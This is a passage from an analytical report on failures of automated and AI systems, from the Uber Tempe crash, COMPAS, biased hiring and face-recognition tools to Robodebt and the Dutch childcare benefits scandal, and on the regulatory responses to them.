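| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
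| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not predict her path. Doing so requires at least two positions, and Uber's software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It then relied on assumptions about the type of object, treating unknown objects as stationary and predicting that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered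 such pedestrians and trained for them.

Uber deliberately suppressed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her that the second had begun. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

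With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 21 metres. By a rough calculation from the board's figures, if the brakes had taken a quarter of a second to respond, the car would still have hit her without the wait, but at roughly 17 mph instead of 39.

The Volvo had its own emergency brakes, which Uber's system switched off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brake unit could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With the emergency brakes on, the car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British track test with a real car and a dummy also ended in a near miss or a much slower impact.

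The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up with one second left. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. They called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, citing research that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times.

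### What the board recommended and what governments did

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber's test division had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely watched the video from the driver-facing cameras.

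The board also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards. The agency invited companies to publish safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The board recommended that NHTSA require and review the assessments, and that Arizona approve a company's safety plan before allowing tests.

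NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers did not agree on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest route to safety. The first point has some merit, since there was no accepted measure of how well a car should perceive its surroundings. But a reviewer would not have needed such a measure to ask how many people sat in the car or who checked the cameras.

Pennsylvania acted sooner, publishing voluntary testing guidance in July 2018. The guidance asks for a second person in the car at speeds above 25 mph, or extra training for a single operator. The officials who wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them.

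The main federal rule, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (June 2021), required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use within the previous 30 seconds. The agency served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). They had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, required a tow or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to report other crashes of automated driving systems monthly.

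In NHTSA's *Emergency Clearance Request* (2021), its chief counsel justified skipping the normal procedure by pointing to recent crashes that had caused deaths and serious injuries. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2021) added that existing reports were quarterly and did not identify which vehicles had automation. These documents link the order to serious crashes in general, but neither names Tempe, so the link to that crash is inferred. The order gives regulators information after a crash, whereas the compulsory safety plan the board proposed might have exposed Uber's weaknesses before one.

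NHTSA has since relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and must report minor ones only in certain cases, such as when damage probably exceeds $1,000. NHTSA explained in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that the earlier one-day deadline kept staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often took several days. It added that most companies contact it immediately after a notable crash anyway.

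### Cruise and Waymo

Prompt contact is useful only if the company gives a complete account. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is sensible unless someone is under the car, so this was another case where a requirement left out a possible situation.

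California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said that the company had not shown them the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection but had not told the officials what to look for. Documents link the suspension to both the crash and the omission.

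Cruise's first reports under the federal order also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A voluntary system would have given regulators much less basis for punishing that omission.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, presents regulators with a different problem because its overall record is good. According to its own published analyses, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Yet on 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It has also issued several software recalls since 2024.

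Driverless cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle freeway closures badly, because closures are rare and barely affect an average over millions of ordinary miles. One software fault can also make a closure dangerous for every car in the fleet. Banning the cars everywhere would probably cause more injuries than it prevented, if human drivers took over the trips. Restricting them where they have failed keeps most of the benefit and treats the incidents at closures as near misses worth acting on, much as aviation treats reports of close calls.

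### Human oversight and the problem of blame

Waymo's cars have no driver whose attention might lapse, but many other AI systems still depend on a human supervisor. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that supervisors can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

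The requirement is one of the postponed high-risk rules. It mostly does not apply directly to cars, which come under EU vehicle-approval law. The Act's preamble mentions neither the Therac-25 nor the Tempe crash, so the link to both is inferred from matching content.

Critics object that naming a human overseer may only shift blame onto that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the company by absorbing the blame for a failure, as a car's bodywork absorbs the force of a crash. The Tempe case supports her argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

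The operator was partly to blame, since she broke a clear rule against using a phone and had time to prevent the crash. But Uber had built its safety case on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, which decades of research had shown people do badly. Punishing her does not make the next operator more attentive.

Article 14 partly answers the objection because it places duties on the provider, and the overseer does not become legally responsible just by being appointed. Its weakness is that it relies on overseers being aware of automation bias, and people can know about the bias and still have it. In a 2010 review that the NTSB cited, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

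Uber made more practical changes after the crash. It restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency brakes on and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures allow for lapses of attention and limit the damage they cause. Regulators could plan for similar lapses in other systems by testing the people who oversee them, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check. Officials who review automated benefit decisions have more time than a driver, but adding a few deliberately wrong cases to their work would show whether they catch errors.

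## Discrimination by algorithm: courts, hiring and face recognition

Discrimination by software is harder to notice than a car crash, because rejected applicants know only about their own cases. People can detect it by comparing many decisions, or by entering the same application twice and changing only the applicant's race or sex.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In November 1986, Joe Collier, a lecturer at St George's in London, passed an open office where an administrator, William Evans, was scoring applications on a computer. Collier asked him to enter the candidate on the screen as a white man. The program, in which lower scores were better, gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the entry to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37. Collier (2020) recalled in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the man would have got an interview and the woman would not.

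The program's author, Geoffrey Franglen, wanted to save his colleagues work and make their choices more consistent. He studied how the selectors graded application forms and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surnames and places of birth. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reported that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race.

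The editorial stressed that the program only reflected the selectors' bias and added none. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Of its students, 12% had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. Selectors at other schools may have discriminated as much or more without leaving a program that anyone could test.

Staff had missed or concealed the problem for years. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Confronted in 1986, Franglen said the program "used to be worse". Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, and many other colleagues ostracised Collier.

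The Commission found the school guilty of discrimination, and a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the finding and had changed its procedures (Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988)). The Commission recommended that everyone who uses a selection program find out what it contains. It also wanted application forms to include a question about race, since nobody could otherwise check for discrimination. Rules for AI written decades later included both ideas.

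### COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants.

The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, and the reporters treated anything above low as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 people, most of them black or white:

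| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk, and white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have been rated low risk.

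Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge outright in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence was that, as the last row shows, a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, so a judge who relied on the score would not be misled about either group. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had ignored the groups' different reoffending rates and exaggerated the errors by counting medium scores as predictions of crime.

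ProPublica had a good answer about the medium scores: when its reporters counted only high scores, the gap widened, with false alarms for 16% of black defendants and 5% of white ones. On the different reoffending rates, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited a statistical model in which black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. That shows a disparity among otherwise similar people, but it does not show that anyone could remove the gap in false alarms and still have scores mean the same thing for both groups.

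The reporters also mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom they had followed for less than two years while dropping comparable people who had not reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The reoffending rates in the table and the shares in its last row are therefore too high. The error should have little effect on the false-alarm rates, because they are based only on people who did not reoffend.

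In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores but could not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Eric Loomis had appealed because a judge used a score produced by a secret formula in sentencing him. The court also required a written warning that studies had questioned how COMPAS classifies minority offenders, and the judgment cites ProPublica's analysis in explaining that warning.

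### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two sides were using measures of fairness that no score can satisfy together in such a population, unless it makes no mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected them with one equation:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
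- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as risky who do reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal for both groups.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags. ProPublica objected to the gap in this rate.

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 50% and 40%, and a score has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both.

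In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 65% of them, or 325. Those 325 must be 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags about 542 people, about 217 of whom do not reoffend. The group has 500 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 217 out of 500, or about 43%.

In the second group, 400 people reoffend and the score flags 260 of them. It flags about 433 people in all, including about 173 of the 600 who do not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of about 29%.

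The score means the same thing in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders, yet an innocent person in the first group is 50% more likely to get a bad score. More people in that group reoffend, so it has more correct bad scores. Because the same share of bad scores is wrong in both groups, it also has more false alarms, and they fall on fewer innocent people. While the base rates differ, a developer can equalise the false positive rates only by making either the predictive values or the shares of reoffenders caught unequal. In the Broward data, lowering the black false positive rate to the white level while keeping the predictive values equal would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ slightly, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. But a court would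 then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which is itself a form of discrimination that US law rarely permits.

The equation shows that some imbalance in COMPAS's errors was unavoidable, but not that white reoffenders had to be rated low risk so much more often than Black reoffenders. The false alarms also remain harmful. If courts treat people with high scores more harshly, that treatment falls more heavily on people who would not reoffend in the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova found that the racial gap persisted even among people charged with minor offences who had few previous arrests.

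The base rates are also doubtful, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that US police had solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch black offenders more often than white ones, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups would overstate the danger from black defendants. This is the most serious problem with Northpointe's defence, and better statistical analysis of the same records cannot solve it.

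A judge without COMPAS would still have to guess who will reoffend, and statistical tools tend to predict this better than people do. The evidence that COMPAS did so was only modest. When one of two defendants went on to reoffend sooner than the other, COMPAS ranked the pair correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's engineers repeated the mistake made at St George's, this time with machine learning. Jeffrey Dastin described the project for Reuters in October 2018. From 2014 a team built software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had realised that the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

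Amazon's engineers made the software neutral towards those terms, but could not rule out that it would sort candidates by sex in other ways. A model can infer sex from hobbies, colleges and turns of phrase, even if the data has no field for it. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

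It is therefore unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired, and the case may be closer to a near miss than an incident. Amazon's engineers found the fault themselves and the company dropped the project, a better reception than Collier got. But the public learned of it only because insiders talked to a reporter, more than a year after the project ended.

### Face recognition

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-analysis software often failed to detect her dark-skinned face. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so for *Gender Shades* (2018) they collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin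 type.

| Error rate | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |

An overall accuracy figure would have hidden most of this disparity. Microsoft and IBM acknowledged the problem and released new versions. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% at Microsoft, 17% at IBM and 4% at Face++. Amazon's product, which they tested for the first time, had a rate of about 31%. Amazon disputed the result, saying that guessing sex is a different task from recognising a person and that the researchers had used an outdated version.

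Amazon's first point is correct, and it limits what *Gender Shades* can prove about policing. NIST provided better evidence on this in 2019, when it tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences, so large ones were avoidable.

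In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. Software had matched a blurry image from a shop's security camera to his old driving-licence photograph. A detective who questioned him the next day conceded that the computer had probably got it wrong, but police did not release him until that evening, about 30 hours after the arrest. By early 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches, most of them of black people. Police do not have to report such cases, so the real number could be higher.

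Police departments usually require officers to treat a match as only a lead and to confirm it. In the Williams case, officers showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen only the shop's video, and she picked out Williams. Her choice was not independent confirmation, because the software searches millions of photographs for the face most like the suspect's, and a witness who then looks at that face is likely to see the likeness too. More accurate software would produce fewer bad matches, but the remaining ones would be more convincing.

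In a 2024 settlement over his arrest, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition match, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one.

### Clearview AI

Williams's picture came from a government database, but Clearview AI, a New York company, made it possible to search for almost anyone. Kashmir Hill revealed in the *New York Times* in January 2020 that the company had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites without asking, and that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had used the resulting search tool. Such a tool does harm even when it makes no errors, because greater accuracy makes it better at identifying strangers at a protest.

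Clearview argued that the photographs were public and that the US Constitution protected its right to collect them, but the websites told it to stop. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that European law did not apply to it because it had no offices or customers in the EU. In the United States, it settled a lawsuit in 2022 by agreeing not to sell most private companies access to its database.

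### The European rules

The European Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, cites *Gender Shades* as evidence that facial analysis programs show racial and gender bias. For bias in reoffending scores, it cites a study of young offenders in Catalonia, not COMPAS. In the impact assessment accompanying its 2021 proposal, the Commission listed risks to fundamental rights among its reasons for acting, and preferred binding duties for high-risk uses to a voluntary label.

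The EU AI Act's main duty on bias is in Article 10, which covers data quality. Providers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. *Gender Shades* shows why representative data matter, but representative data would not have helped at St George's, where the program accurately reproduced the selectors' real decisions. To address that problem, Article 10 separately requires providers to look for and correct biases likely to lead to discrimination. The Act also allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under safeguards, which is close to what the Commission for Racial Equality had asked for in 1988.

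The Act's preamble warns that hiring software may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination against women and other groups. This description closely fits Amazon's tool, but the preamble names no company, so the link is an inference if judged by the law's text alone. Article 10 is one of the postponed high-risk rules.

Another postponed rule requires two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police. The Detroit case suggests that the rule will do little to prevent mistaken matches if both people merely compare the same two pictures.

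The EU AI Act's ban on building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping has applied since February 2025. In an October 2021 resolution on AI in policing, the European Parliament named Clearview and called for a ban on police use of private face databases. In 2023 it added the scraping ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, to the bill. The resolution shows that Clearview prompted the Parliament's concern, though the Act's preamble refers only to the "feeling of mass surveillance". It is doubtful that the ban adds much, because European regulators had already found Clearview's scraping illegal under data-protection law but had trouble making a company without European offices obey.

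### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

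Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found only 18 published audits. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

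Colorado went much further in 2024, when it passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the law's two main requirements as annual impact assessments and reasonable care by developers and users of high-risk systems. The law never took effect, because legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, as Government Technology reported, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops both requirements. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay.

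From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to software used in decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public services. If a bank in Colorado uses a software-generated score to refuse a loan, for example, it must have told the applicant beforehand that it uses such software, and must explain the software's part in the decision within 30 days of refusing. The applicant can correct false data, though not the score itself, and can ask a person to reconsider "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the software and must not defer to it automatically. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action.

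Older discrimination laws still apply. A company cannot defend itself by saying that software made the decision, and courts must divide the blame between the developer and the user according to their fault. But the new law relies heavily on individuals to complain, and an individual usually cannot see a pattern of discrimination, which the abandoned impact assessments might have revealed. Companies must keep records for three years, which will help those who do sue.

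In early December 2026 it is unclear how firmly Colorado will enforce the law. The attorney general published draft rules in October, with a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Consumer groups led by EPIC asked for stronger rules. The AI company xAI is also challenging the law, and LawFuel reported in June that a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, was still telling companies in late November to prepare for 1 January.

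### What a bias audit can and cannot settle

An auditor can determine whether software treats two otherwise identical people differently, as Collier did in a few minutes. With enough data, an auditor can also find that a program works badly for one group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, and the developer can then fix it. In that case, better software helped everyone, because the sex of each person photographed was known and reducing errors for some people didn't require more errors for others.

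COMPAS is a harder case because its result on the Broward data depends on the test, and an auditor who published only one result could mislead readers even if it was accurate. COMPAS roughly passes Northpointe's test of equal predictive value but fails ProPublica's test of equal false alarm rates. Under New York's method, with a low score as the favourable outcome, its impact ratio is 0.63, since 41% of black defendants and 65% of white defendants received a low score. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 in hiring as a warning sign.

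*Systemic Data Bias in Real-World AI Systems* (Falelakis, Dimara and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) criticises the EU AI Act for not requiring any particular measure of fairness, which leaves providers free to choose their own. The criticism is partly right, since a company will prefer the test that its product passes. But a single compulsory measure would suit some uses badly. False alarms matter most when they can put someone in jail, whereas a hospital looking for patients who need extra care should worry more about the patients it misses. Lawmakers could instead name a measure for each use, or require companies to report several measures and defend their choice.

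An employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so an auditor cannot calculate how many good candidates the software turned away. New York's ratio ignores ability, which makes it easy to compute, but it cannot distinguish a biased tool from a real difference between groups of applicants. An auditor who has only arrest records also cannot work out how much of a difference in base rates comes from policing. That would require other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims, and someone would still have to decide which errors are worse.

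## Automated government decisions that people could not contest

Under the Robodebt scheme, from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people based on a calculation that could not show whether they owed any. In failures of this kind, a public body acts on a computed result without adequate evidence, and the person affected must disprove it. Some of these systems also discriminate. Robodebt applied the same calculation to everyone, but a Dutch risk model counted foreign nationality against parents who applied for childcare benefits.

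### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian law ties income support to what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings are low. The tax office knows only what employers report, which may be one total for the year. The Department of Human Services had long compared those totals with the earnings that recipients declared. Where the two differed widely, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

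Robodebt eliminated most of that work. Recipients had to explain the difference online, and if they did not, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. For example, a woman might earn A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and draw benefit for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

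1. Her employer reports A$19,500 for the year, which is 13 fortnights at A$1,500.
2. The system divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned A$750 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.
3. Someone earning A$750 would be entitled to only A$250 in benefit.
4. She correctly received A$550, so the system finds an overpayment of A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$3,900 in all.
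5. A 10% penalty, which officials called a "recovery fee", could raise the bill to A$4,290.

An average matches each fortnight's income only if the income is steady. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the government's own data contradicted the assumption that it was. Averaging could therefore show a debt for someone who owed nothing.

She could have stopped the debt by proving what she earned in each fortnight, but the scheme made that hard. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described the obstacles in an overview that appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. Some people logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual earnings, but were not warned that the system would then average them. The letters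 asked about earnings up to five years back, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of the people the online system had dealt with. Carney reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people in total.

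### The warnings and what officials did with them

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. Both had warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubt that averaging is consistent with the law | By March 2015 the proposal for cabinet leaves out averaging and states that no new law is needed |
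| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers and welfare groups describe false debts, and one report concerns a young man's suicide | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts that rest on averaging alone | Human Services corrects those cases, does not appeal and goes on averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz drafts advice that averaging is not permissible | Social Services leaves the advice in draft |
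| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged data cannot by themselves prove a debt | In November the minister announces an end to debts based only on such data |

The department did the most damage by not appealing when it lost at the tribunal. An appeal could have let a higher tribunal or a court settle the question for everyone. Because first-level decisions were unpublished, other debtors could not learn that someone with the same problem had won. Carney calculates that only about one false debt in 2,000 ever reached the tribunal.

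The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 officials gave him new legal advice that supported averaging and at first withheld the 2014 advice that did not. When he pressed them for it, they gave an explanation for the contradiction that the commission found untrue. His report, which Human Services staff helped shape, concluded that the debts were accurate, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2018 the Clayton Utz advice did not reach the department running the scheme, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

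Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the second case, the government settled and accepted a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney says A$1.751 billion in total was to be repaid or written off, though the commission's wording suggests that this figure covers only write-offs. Carney puts the total cost, including compensation, at A$2.4 billion. That compensation includes a further A$475 million that the court approved in June 2026. The government had expected the original package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

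The commissioner, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. She also found that fraud in the welfare system was tiny, contrary to what ministers had implied. In a sealed chapter, she referred individuals for further investigation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

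Dutch parents received an allowance for most of their childcare costs and paid the rest. The tax authority administered the allowance under an all-or-nothing rule. If a year of care cost €10,000 and the state paid €8,000 of it, a parent who could prove paying only €1,900 of the remaining €2,000 might have to return the full €8,000. The Raad van State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The public administration scholar Bert Marseille was among its critics, Dutch News reported in *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

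In 2013 a benefit fraud that cost about €4 million put officials under intense political pressure, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. That year the Dutch tax authority introduced a self-learning model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials investigated those with high scores. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* concluded that its use amounted to racial profiling. The privacy regulator found that in May 2018 the authority still held data on the second nationalities of 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014 (NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020)).

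Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, published figures for 2018 on applications with high allowances and high risk scores. Among these, the odds of selection for investigation were 3.5 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others. The ratio does not show how much of the gap came from the nationality question, since a low income also raised the score.

Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a demand for more than €100,000. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (Heikkilä, 2022) reports that the scandal pushed tens of thousands of families into debt, that some victims died by suicide, and that more than a thousand children were placed in foster care. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary report, though he formed a new one about a year later. By November 2021 about 15,000 people had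 received €30,000 each in compensation, and thousands were still waiting.

The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. It later fined the authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, many of whom did not know they were on it (Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)). The fines probably deterred nobody, because one part of the state was paying another.

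### SyRI and the exam grades

The District Court of The Hague had already stopped another system, SyRI, in February 2020. A 2014 law allowed officials to link tax, benefit, housing and other records and run a risk model over them to find people worth investigating for fraud. The government refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because neither the people affected nor the judges could check how the system worked. The judges did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, and the government did not appeal.

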